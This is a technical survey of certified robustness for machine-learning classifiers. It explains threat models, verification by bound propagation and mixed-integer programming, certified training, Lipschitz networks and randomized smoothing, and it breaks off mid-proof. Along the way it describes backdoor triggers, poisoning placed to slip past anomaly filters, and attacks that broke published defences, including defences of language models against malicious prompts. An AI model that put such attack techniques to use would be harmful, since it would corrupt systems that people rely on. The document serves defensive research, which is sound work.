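# Certified robustness of machine-learning models to evasion and poisoning attacks: what the proofs establish and what they leave open

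## Evasion, poisoning and the form of a certificate

Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that studies models whose predictions come with a mathematical proof of resistance to attack. It grew out of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that deliberately feed misleading data to learning systems and of defences against them. Most of the work is on classifiers, which are functions that take an input, such as a photograph or an email, and return one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "spam". A training procedure builds a classifier from a dataset of correctly labelled examples.

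An evasion attack changes an input to a model that is already in use. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of altered images that lead a vision system to read stop signs as speed-limit signs.

A poisoning attack changes a model by changing its training data. Systems trained on data from the public are the natural target, since an attacker may need only a user account to contribute. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, added 3% malicious data to a spam filter's training set and raised the filter's test error from 3% to 24%.

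A backdoor attack is a poisoning attack whose effect appears only when the input carries a trigger chosen by the attacker. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with small yellow squares on them to a road-sign dataset and labels them all as speed-limit signs. The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly, so a routine test doesn't reveal the attack, but it misclassifies any stop sign with a yellow square. The attacker changes both the training data and, later, the sign itself.

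### Why researchers turned to proofs

Attacking a defence and counting the failures has a poor record as a way to judge it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference. None came with a proof, and all were meant to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. The standard attack of the time followed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest, in many small steps. Seven of the nine defences worked by spoiling the gradient, for instance through a step that has no derivative or through random changes to the input. This stalled the attack but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues substituted usable approximations for the spoiled gradients and broke six of the seven completely and the other in part, within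 the limits that each defence's designers had set on the attacker.

New attacks also broke defences against poisoning. A common defence filters out training points that look anomalous. Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks they tried could get past five such filters, then designed three that could. The increase in spam-filter error from 3% to 24% happened with anomaly filters in place. One technique was to place the malicious points close together, so that a filter that discards points far from their neighbours would keep them.

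The pattern has carried over to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defences against malicious prompts. Their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences, while the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Breaking defences is also becoming less work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported that a language model from early 2025 could attack 21% of the real image-classifier defences in their benchmark on its own.

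Athalye and colleagues trace the difficulty to an asymmetry between the attacker, who has to find one way past a defence, and the defender, who has to show that none exists. No list of failed attacks can prove that a defence is secure. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) make the same point about poisoning in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. The space of possible poisoning attacks is nearly limitless, so a defence that stops the known ones may still fail against a new one.

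### Threat models

A certificate can rule out attacks only if the attacker's changes are limited. Without limits, an attacker could replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a speed-limit sign, and the model's prediction should then change. Every certificate therefore starts from a threat model, which states what an attacker may change and by how much. A full description of an attacker would also cover goals and knowledge. Work on certificates usually assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence because, as Steinhardt and colleagues note, relying on secrecy is poor security practice and a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details anyway. This assumption makes little difference to a proof that covers every permitted change, since the proof holds however the attacker chooses among them.

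For evasion, the usual limit is a distance. A computer stores an image as a long list of numbers, and a norm measures the size of a change to that list:

- l0 counts how many numbers changed.
- l1 adds up the sizes of the changes.
- l2 is ordinary straight-line distance.
- l-infinity is the largest change to any single number.

The norm ball of radius r around an input x contains every input within distance r of x. For an input of two numbers, the l2 ball is a disc, the l-infinity ball a square and the l1 ball a diamond. Real images have many thousands of numbers, and the choice of norm matters a good deal. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that when brightness levels from 0 to 255 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an l2 distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels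 by 8 levels each. Norm balls stand in for changes too small to matter to a person, but a real attacker need not stay inside one.

For poisoning, the limit is usually a number of training examples, but papers differ in which changes they allow. Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker add examples but not alter existing ones, on the grounds that systems constantly take in new data, whereas changing stored data requires a break-in. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) allows insertions and deletions. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker replace up to a set number of examples, either with anything in a bounded domain or only with points close to the originals. An attacker who can change only labels is a special case.

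### The two guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no attack within the threat model changes a given prediction, or pushes a given error past a bound. Write f for a trained classifier. The guarantee against evasion at an input x is:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r: f(x′) = f(x)

The certificate applies to a fixed model, input x, norm and radius r. It covers every x′ in the norm ball of radius r around x, including any produced by attacks that nobody has yet invented. The certified radius at x is the largest r for which the certificate holds.

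The simplest case is a linear classifier with two labels, which computes a score w·x + b and chooses the label by the score's sign. Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, and the length of w is 5. Moving x by a distance d changes the score by at most 5d, so the score stays positive as long as d is below 4. Every input less than 4 away from x therefore gets the same label, but a step slightly longer than 4 straight towards the boundary changes it. In general, this distance is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. Cohen and colleagues use the linear classifier, with this distance, as their example of a classifier that can be certified without modification.

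A neural network has no such shortcut, but the task has the same form. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), states it as a minimisation. For each wrong label, the quantity to minimise over the norm ball is the network's score for the right label minus its score for the wrong one. If the minimum is positive for every wrong label, no point in the ball changes the prediction. A verifier, a program that tries to settle such questions, is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it certifies every true one, given enough time. A verifier that finds the minimum exactly is both. One that computes only a lower bound on the minimum is still sound, but it will fail to certify some robust inputs. "Not certified" can then mean either that the model is weak or that the bound is loose, and one cannot tell which from the output alone.

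Poisoning requires one more symbol. Let A be the training procedure, so that A(D) is the classifier it builds from the dataset D. The guarantee at an input x is:

for all D′ that differ from D in at most m examples: A(D′)(x) = A(D)(x)

Here the test input x stays fixed and the dataset varies. Each D′ may produce a different classifier, with every internal parameter changed, and the claim is only that all these classifiers agree at x. The training procedure must also stay fixed, including its random choices. Training normally involves such choices, for example the starting parameters and the order of the examples, and a different random seed gives a different model even on identical data. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples and fix the seeds, so that the result depends only on the set of examples. The guarantees of Sosnin and colleagues likewise hold for one particular seed.

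The attack size m is not always comparable between papers. Levine and Feizi count the examples that belong to one dataset but not the other, so replacing a single example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. Under a threat model that counts replacements, the same attack has size one.

Both formulas also apply when the input or dataset in hand has already been attacked, provided the measure of difference is symmetric. A defender rarely knows whether a dataset is clean. If D is the result of at most m changes to a clean dataset, that clean dataset is one of the D′, and the certificate proves that the poisoning did not change the prediction at x.

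A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the test input. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, treat the training set and the test input as one joint input and require the prediction to hold for every permitted corruption of the pair. Their threat model has four separate budgets: how many training examples change, how far the features of each may move, how far its label may move, and how far the test input may move. The guarantee reduces to an evasion guarantee when the first budget is zero and to a poisoning guarantee when the last is zero. With four budgets there is no single radius, so they describe a region of tolerable combinations.

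An ordinary poisoning guarantee can also cover backdoors. When applied to an input that carries the trigger, such as the stop sign with its yellow square, it shows that the poisoned model gives the same answer as a cleanly trained one would. This protects against the backdoor if the yellow square alone does not fool a clean model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states this assumption for defences that take a vote among separately trained models.

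### Stability and correctness

The true label appears in neither formula, so a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable but not that it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, which is certified everywhere but useless. They add that an adversarial example can itself be certified, because an attacker who moves an input beyond its certified radius may reach a point where the wrong label is equally stable. A certificate for an incoming input therefore does not show whether someone has tampered with that input, which is one reason they dispute that certificates amount to security.

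Measuring correctness requires test data with known labels. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On a test set split evenly between spam and ordinary mail, the constant classifier scores 50% at every radius, which makes its failure to distinguish the two easy to see. The poisoning version replaces r with m.

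### What a certificate can be about

The two formulas concern one prediction at a time. Levine and Feizi contrast such pointwise guarantees with older results that bound a model's average error on data from the same source as the clean training set. Steinhardt and colleagues prove one of these average-case results, an approximate upper bound on the average test loss that any attacker can cause by adding a given fraction of malicious examples. The owner of a spam filter could use it to estimate how badly the filter might perform overall, but not how it would classify any particular email.

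Averaging pointwise certificates over a test set also bounds the error, but it assumes a stronger attacker, who can choose the worst poisoned training set for each test input separately. A real attacker must choose one poisoned training set for all the inputs, so the actual error may be lower than this bound.

A certificate can instead cover a model over all inputs at once. In the version Cullen and colleagues describe, the model can abstain, and any two inputs within distance r of each other must either share a label or include at least one on which the model abstains. The model therefore keeps a strip of abstention between its classes. Without abstention, requiring every such pair to share a label would be too strong to be useful, because a classifier with two labels has a boundary somewhere, and inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together.

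Sosnin and colleagues certify a training procedure. They take any measure of harm to the trained model, such as the number of errors on a chosen test set, and look for the largest value that any permitted change to the training data could produce. The pointwise poisoning guarantee is the special case in which the harm is a change in the predicted label at one input.

Some of these guarantees are deterministic, so the property holds if the proof is right, while others hold with a stated confidence. Cohen and colleagues study classifiers that decide by majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. They cannot compute the exact size of the majority, so they estimate it from a sample. Their procedure has a chance of at most α, which they set to 0.001, of returning a radius that is too large. This chance comes from the defender's sampling, not the attacker's luck. Across 1,000 inputs, the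 procedure would issue at most one false certificate on average. The bound of Steinhardt and colleagues depends instead on two assumptions about the data, that training and test error are close and that filtering out outliers does little harm to the clean examples. The defender could not prove the second assumption by sampling more.

### Bracketing the true value

Attacks and proofs bound robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every attack in the threat model. Empirical robustness, the accuracy under the attacks tried so far, is an upper bound because an untried attack may still succeed. Certified accuracy from a sound method is a lower bound because it counts only inputs with a proof, and some robust inputs may lack one.

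If a model classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly, an attack finds adversarial examples for 30 of those 90, and a verifier certifies 45 of the remaining 60, then robust accuracy lies between 45% and 60%, and the status of 15 inputs is unknown. Better attacks lower the upper bound, and tighter proofs raise the lower one. The same ordering holds for distances at a single input. The certified radius is at most the true robust radius (*Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, 2022), which is at most the distance to the nearest known adversarial example.

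Attacks and certificates sometimes give the same figure for robust accuracy. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, ran a complete verifier on a classifier trained on a dataset of handwritten digits, with an l-infinity limit of 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test inputs and a certificate for all the others, so the robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%, the first exact figure for a classifier on that dataset. For poisoning, the algorithm of Steinhardt and colleagues produces both an upper bound on the loss and a candidate attack. The gap between the bound and the loss that the attack causes shows how much the bound could overstate the worst-case loss.

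A certificate's lower bound and an attack's upper bound on robust accuracy bracket the true value only if both describe the same model under the same threat model. This is easy to get wrong with voting methods, because their certificates apply to the vote and not to the individual networks. An attack that defeats one network therefore doesn't give an upper bound for the whole system, and the system's certificate doesn't cover a single network deployed on its own.

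## Proofs that bound every output of a network

To certify a neural network at an input, a verifier must show that the correct label scores highest for every input in the norm ball. It cannot check these inputs one at a time because there are too many. Even with only two permitted values per pixel, a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*). One alternative is to pass the whole set of permitted inputs through the network, layer by layer, and bound the possible outputs. Another is to limit how much the network can magnify any change to its input.

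A simple network alternates linear layers with activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of constants b. Convolutional layers, common in image models, are linear layers whose weights repeat. An activation function then acts on each resulting number separately. The usual choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number computed this way is the output of one neuron, and the last layer produces the scores. The ReLU bends at zero, which makes the network nonlinear and its robustness harder to prove. Without activation functions, the whole network would be a single linear function, and the distance calculation for linear classifiers would show whether each prediction is robust.

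### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. An l-infinity ball of radius ε is already a set of intervals, since each input number can move by at most ε in either direction. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and half-width r. A linear layer turns these into

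μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. The half-widths add up whatever the signs of the weights, because in the worst case every input sits at the less favourable end of its interval. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it simply maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. At the last layer, the verifier checks that the lower limit of the right label's score exceeds the upper limit of every other score. All this costs about as much as running the network twice.

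Interval propagation is sound but can be very loose. For example, a network might have one input x, two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x), and a single score h1 − h2 + 0.1, whose sign decides the label. If x lies anywhere in [0.4, 0.6], both hidden neurons equal x, so the score is always 0.1 and the label never changes. Interval propagation starts with centre 0.5 and half-width 0.1, and gives both neurons that same interval. The score then has centre 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.1 and half-width 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, which gives the interval [−0.1, 0.3]. Because this interval includes negative numbers, the verifier cannot certify the label, even though no input in the range changes it.

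A score of −0.1 is impossible because it would need both h1 = 0.4 and h2 = 0.6, which occur at different values of x. Intervals give the range of each neuron but not how the neurons vary together. In a deep network, this loss of information can build up from layer to layer.

Gowal and colleagues recover part of it by merging the subtraction of one label's score from the other's into the last layer's weights before they compute any bounds. If a neuron adds the same amount to both scores, its contribution then cancels out. This doesn't help in the example, where the score is already a single difference and h1 and h2 are related because both depend on the input.

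### Linear bounds

A verifier can keep that connection by storing a formula for each neuron instead of two numbers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds each neuron from above and below by linear functions of its input. DeepPoly, the system of Singh and colleagues, works similarly. The verifier starts from the score and replaces neurons with their formulas, working back layer by layer until only the network's input remains.

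In the example, the input to both ReLUs is positive throughout [0.4, 0.6], so h1 = h2 = x exactly. Substituting these values into the score gives x − x + 0.1 = 0.1. The lower bound is therefore 0.1, which is positive, so the verifier certifies the network.

Not every ReLU is so convenient. Suppose a ReLU's input z can range from l to u. If l is at least 0, the output h equals z, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. In both cases the formula is exact. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is called unstable, and no single linear function describes it. The verifier then uses a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every pair (z, h) the neuron can produce. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gives the standard one:

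h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against z, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU's graph is the two lower edges, and the neuron never produces the other points in the triangle. With l = −2 and u = 2, for instance, the triangle allows any h from 0 to 1 at z = 0, but the neuron outputs 0.

A small network from Singh and colleagues shows how much precision this costs. Two inputs, x1 and x2, lie between −1 and 1. The hidden neurons receive z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, each of which ranges from −2 to 2, and their ReLUs output h1 and h2. Intervals limit each output to 2 and therefore the sum h1 + h2 to 4. The upper edge of each triangle is h ≤ 0.5z + 1, so substitution gives

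h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

Here x2 cancels, as x did before. The true maximum is 2, so the linear bounds halve the intervals' error.

To compute a lower bound on a score, a verifier uses the lower line of every neuron with a positive weight and the upper line of every neuron with a negative weight. The triangle has two lower edges, but the verifier keeps only one lower line per neuron, because keeping two would give a sum of p neurons 2ᵖ possible lower bounds. DeepPoly chooses whichever of h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z leaves the smaller area. Any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 is also valid, and a later method called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes α to raise the final bound. Every choice of slopes in this range gives a true bound, so the adjustment can stop at any time without invalidating the proof.

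Once only the input remains, the verifier knows that the score is at least a·x + c for some list of coefficients a and constant c. The minimum of such a function over a ball of radius ε around x₀ has a closed form:

a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

If the ball is defined by the lp norm, the verifier measures the coefficients in the dual norm, lq. For an l-infinity ball, it sums their absolute values. For an l2 ball, it takes their Euclidean norm, which is the same calculation as for a linear classifier.

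Zhang and colleagues extended the method beyond ReLUs to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, whose S-shaped curve they enclose between straight lines. Other verifiers replace the pairs of lines with other shapes, such as zonotopes. A zonotope represents the neurons' values as sums of the same few adjustable quantities, so it also retains some of the dependencies between those values.

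### Complete methods

When a linear bound fails to certify an input, a complete method can settle the question by treating the ReLU exactly.

Mixed-integer programming, the method behind the exact robust accuracy of Tjeng and colleagues, gives each unstable neuron a switch s that must be either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

With s = 1, the inequalities force h = z, and with s = 0 they force h = 0. An optimisation program then searches for the smallest lead of the right label over all inputs and switch settings. If s could take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities would describe exactly the triangle above, so the triangle relaxation is the same problem without the requirement that switches be whole numbers. That requirement makes the problem slow to solve, because k unstable neurons have 2ᵏ possible settings and the general problem is NP-complete. Stable neurons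 need no switch, so these verifiers first work to tighten l and u.

Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, reaches the same answer through logic. The verifier searches for a permitted input that gets a wrong label. In Ehlers's version, a logic solver chooses whether the ReLU is on or off for some neurons, and a linear-programming solver checks whether any such input is consistent with those choices, using triangles for the undecided neurons. If no input is consistent, the solver looks for a small group of choices that already conflict and rules out every later combination that contains them, which can eliminate a large part of the search. If an input is consistent with a choice for every neuron, it is a real adversarial example. If the solver rules out every combination, the original input is certified.

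Branch and bound combines this kind of case analysis with fast linear bounds. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the combination as the basis of most modern verifiers. For example, suppose the network of Singh and colleagues has the score 2.5 − h1 − h2, and the verifier must prove that the score is always positive. Since h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, the score is at least 0.5. But the linear bounds allow a sum of 3, so they guarantee only that the score is at least −0.5.

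The verifier therefore splits the first neuron into its two cases:

- If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 exactly, and h2 ≤ 0.5z2 + 1 ≤ 2. The score is at least 0.5, which settles this case.
- If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 = z1 exactly, but the triangle for the second neuron still allows a sum of 3, so the verifier splits again. With z2 ≥ 0 the sum is z1 + z2 = 2x1, and with z2 ≤ 0 it is z1 = x1 + x2. Neither exceeds 2, so the score is at least 0.5 in both.

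These three cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. Trying every combination of the two neurons' states would have taken four cases. In a real network with thousands of neurons, researchers hope that most branches close early, but the tree of cases can still grow exponentially. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes that verifiers tighten their bounds after each split to slow this growth, and rely on rules of thumb to prune the tree.

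The best-known program of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which its developers describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The α stands for the adjustable slopes, and the β for a multiplier used when neurons are split. Fixing a neuron as "on" adds the condition z ≥ 0, but ordinary linear bounds are still minimised over the whole ball, including points that violate the condition. β-CROWN therefore adds a multiple of the condition to the formula. Suppose x lies in [−1, 1], the current branch requires x ≥ 0, and the score is at least x + 0.5. Over the whole interval, the minimum of this formula is −0.5. On the branch, −x is never positive, so adding β(−x) with β ≥ 0 cannot raise the formula there, and the bound remains valid. With β = 1, the formula becomes 0.5 everywhere, which proves the branch safe. The program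 adjusts α and β together.

Verifiers can also divide the input region, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes as the alternative to fixing a neuron. α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove impossible points from the relaxation, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. Its search runs largely on graphics processors because the bounds for many branches can be computed in parallel. Bright, a new verifier by Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva included in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), also combines bound propagation, branching and optional mixed-integer programming. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) keeps the branching of α,β-CROWN but computes each branch's bound with a tighter method for l2 balls.

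In practice, users set a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it returns "unknown", like an incomplete one.

### Certified training

Verifiers analyze a network that is already trained, whereas certified training uses the bounds during training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the true labels. Ideally, robust training would reduce the largest loss in the norm ball around each training example, but finding that maximum is as hard as exact verification.

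Adversarial training, the main empirical defence, runs an attack and uses the loss at the adversarial example it finds. As *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains, this is a lower bound on the true worst case, since a better attack might have found something worse. The resulting networks tend to resist such attacks but are difficult to certify. Certified training uses an upper bound. Gowal and colleagues propagate intervals to the last layer and build a set of worst-case scores, with the right label at its lower limit and every other label at its upper limit. No single input may produce all these scores together, but the loss computed from them is at least as large as the loss at any point in the ball. Their training loss is

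κ × (loss on the ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on the worst-case scores)

Starting with the full radius makes training unstable, because the intervals in an untrained network are very wide. Gowal and colleagues begin with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and then slowly raise ε to its target and lower κ, typically to one half. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes another remedy, blending the intervals with tighter linear bounds early in training.

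Training with the loosest bound available can work because training changes the network in ways that tighten the bound. In the first example, let the score be v1h1 − v2h2 + 0.1, so that the original network has v1 = v2 = 1. The interval for the score has half-width 0.1(|v1| + |v2|), so the worst-case loss favours smaller weights. With v1 = v2 = 0, the score is still 0.1 for every x, but the interval shrinks to that single value. The two networks compute the same function, but interval propagation can certify only the second.

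The same pressure acts on every layer of a real network. It discourages large weights that cancel each other, and some of those weights would have helped to tell the labels apart, so networks trained on interval bounds lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. But computing the bounds takes only about as much computation as two runs of the network, which let Gowal and colleagues train larger networks than was practical with tighter bounds.

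After training of this kind, the user still has to run a verifier on each new input to certify it. This verifier can differ from the one used in training, and there is good reason to try a stronger one. Gowal and colleagues cite earlier findings that training with one method's bounds tends to produce networks that only that method can certify, so they checked their trained networks with a mixed-integer verifier.

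### Lipschitz certificates

The second strategy does not follow any particular set of inputs. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for all x and x′

Let F(x) be the list of a network's scores and measure both distances in l2. Call the lead of the predicted label over its closest rival the margin, M. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most Ld. The most efficient way to close the gap is to lower the leading score and raise its rival by equal amounts. A movement of length s then changes each score by s/√2 and closes the gap by 2s/√2 = √2·s. The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·d, and the label cannot change as long as this is less than M:

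certified radius = M / (√2·L)

With L = 1, a margin of 1 certifies a radius of 1/√2, or about 0.71. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to lp norms by replacing √2 with 2^(1/q).

The certificate takes little computation because L depends only on the network. The user computes L once, and each new input then needs a single run of the network, a subtraction and a division. But the method depends on a small and reliable L. In an illustration by Brau and colleagues, an ordinary image classifier has a margin of 10.2 on one image, yet the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 has a margin of only about a third of a unit on the same image, but certifies a radius of about 0.24.

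Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is impractical, so the usual method multiplies the layers' constants to get an upper bound L. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1. The bound can be far larger than the true constant. In the first example, the step from x to the pair (x, x) has constant √2, and so does the step from that pair to the score h1 − h2 + 0.1. Their product is 2, but the true constant is 0 because the score never changes. When the sign of a single score decides the label, the certified radius is the score's absolute value divided by L, which is 0.1/2 = 0.05 here. Interval propagation certifies the same radius in this example because neither method accounts for h1 and h2 canceling.

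Researchers therefore design networks for which the product is close to the truth. They usually make every layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never increases distances, so that the product is at most 1. The product is loose when one layer stretches a direction that the next layer shrinks. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, avoid this mismatch because they treat all directions alike. Brau and colleagues sort the ways of imposing the constraint by where it enters:

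- In the loss. A penalty grows as a weight matrix W departs from orthogonality, measured by the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix. The result is only approximately orthogonal.
- In the layer's formula. Training adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and a fixed formula converts it into a permitted one. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal. For convolutions, several designs apply such a formula separately to each frequency of the image.
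- In the optimiser. The weights start out orthogonal, and each training step moves them along the set of orthogonal matrices, so they never leave it.

These constraints make L known but don't enlarge the margin, so a 1-Lipschitz network trained in the ordinary way may have correct certificates with radii near zero. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the radii unchanged, because it also multiplies L by ten. Suitable losses penalise any example whose margin falls below √2·L·ε, where ε is the target radius. GloRo adds an "abstain" score equal to the second-highest score plus √2·L·ε. The predicted label's score exceeds the abstain score exactly when the input has a certificate at ε, so ordinary classification training with the added score also trains for certification.

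Lipschitz networks long remained small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that most had at most 32 million parameters, partly because the conversion formulas add computation to every training step. BRONet, a 2025 design that Brau and colleagues discuss, builds its layers from reflections. Its loss gives less weight to examples that already have large margins, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the rest.

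LipNeXt's optimiser keeps the weight matrices orthogonal. Each step multiplies a weight matrix by the exponential of a small matrix. Because that matrix is small, the first few terms of the exponential's power series are accurate enough. Small errors still accumulate, so once per pass through the training data the program replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Hu and colleagues also remove convolutions. They prove that a convolution on a single channel of an image, with the edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image, with or without flipping its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its features one position horizontally or vertically, which mixes neighbouring parts of the image with very little computation. These changes made it possible to train networks with one to two billion parameters.

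*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends the idea beyond whole-image labels by adapting a standard network that labels every pixel, as a medical scan might require.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to certify this way. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so the effect of a small change grows with the size of the input, and no finite constant bounds it for all inputs. Researchers have proposed Lipschitz substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Hu and colleagues avoided attention for this reason.

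### What the proofs assume

Some methods suit one norm ball better than another. Intervals match an l-infinity ball exactly but an l2 ball poorly. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so the corners of the smallest box around an l2 ball are √3072, or about 55, times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For such images, an l2 certificate of radius r guarantees an l-infinity radius of only about r/55. CROWN's closed form covers every lp norm with p at least 1, which excludes l0. Ehlers's verifier accepts any set of inputs described by linear inequalities.

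The mathematics also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish proofs about the ideal network from proofs about the network as it runs on a particular machine. Because of rounding, a property proved for the ideal network can fail on the machine. Lipschitz certificates can be wrong even without rounding, because a common way to estimate a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, which can make L too small and the certified radius too large. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a method that approaches the norm from above.

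The method must also support every operation in the network. Bound propagation needs valid upper and lower bounds for each operation, and the software library behind α,β-CROWN supplies them for a wide range, including the components of transformers. Ehlers's exact search requires piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLUs, though α,β-CROWN can now branch on curved ones too. Lipschitz methods need a finite Lipschitz constant for each layer. Even when a method supports every layer, a large network may still be impractical to verify because, as Cullen and colleagues point out, bound propagation takes more time and memory as the model grows.

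All these methods require the network's weights, so someone who can only query a model through an online service cannot use them to certify it. A certificate holds only for the weights it was computed for, so a network needs a new proof after further training or compression to lower precision.

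## Proofs by majority vote over noisy inputs

Randomized smoothing builds a certified classifier from an ordinary model, called the base classifier, without needing access to its weights. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the base classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. The size of the majority determines a certified radius.

Write f for the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is defined by

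g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c)

where η is Gaussian noise: every number in the input changes by an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The user chooses σ, and in the standard method it is the same for every input.

Suppose label A wins at x with a share of at least pA, and no other label has a share above pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A at every input whose l2 distance from x is less than

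R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1.28 at 0.9 and −1.28 at 0.1, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. If pA is at least 0.9, the other labels share at most 0.1, so with σ = 0.5, R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

Setting pB = 1 − pA simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA), which most implementations use. This can understate the radius when there are many labels. If A has 60% of the vote and its closest rival has 20%, the full formula gives a radius of 0.27 at σ = 0.5, but the simplified one gives only 0.13.

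The theorem holds for any f, including a network of any size or design, or an entire training run followed by a prediction.

### Why the radius holds

In the two-label case, suppose an attacker moves the input a distance d, from x to x′. The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and f assigns A to at least a share pA of that cloud. The noisy copies of x′ form a cloud of the same shape around x′. The proof must show that f also assigns A to more than half of this shifted cloud.

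The defender knows only f's vote at x, so Cohen and colleagues look for the worst classifier consistent with that vote. The ratio of the density of the cloud around x′ to the density of the cloud around x rises steadily in the direction of the attack and stays constant at right angles to it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, implies that a classifier with a fixed share for A at x minimizes A's share at x′ by assigning A to the points where this ratio is lowest. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack.

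To leave a share pA of the original cloud on A's side, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The attack brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by d, so A's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

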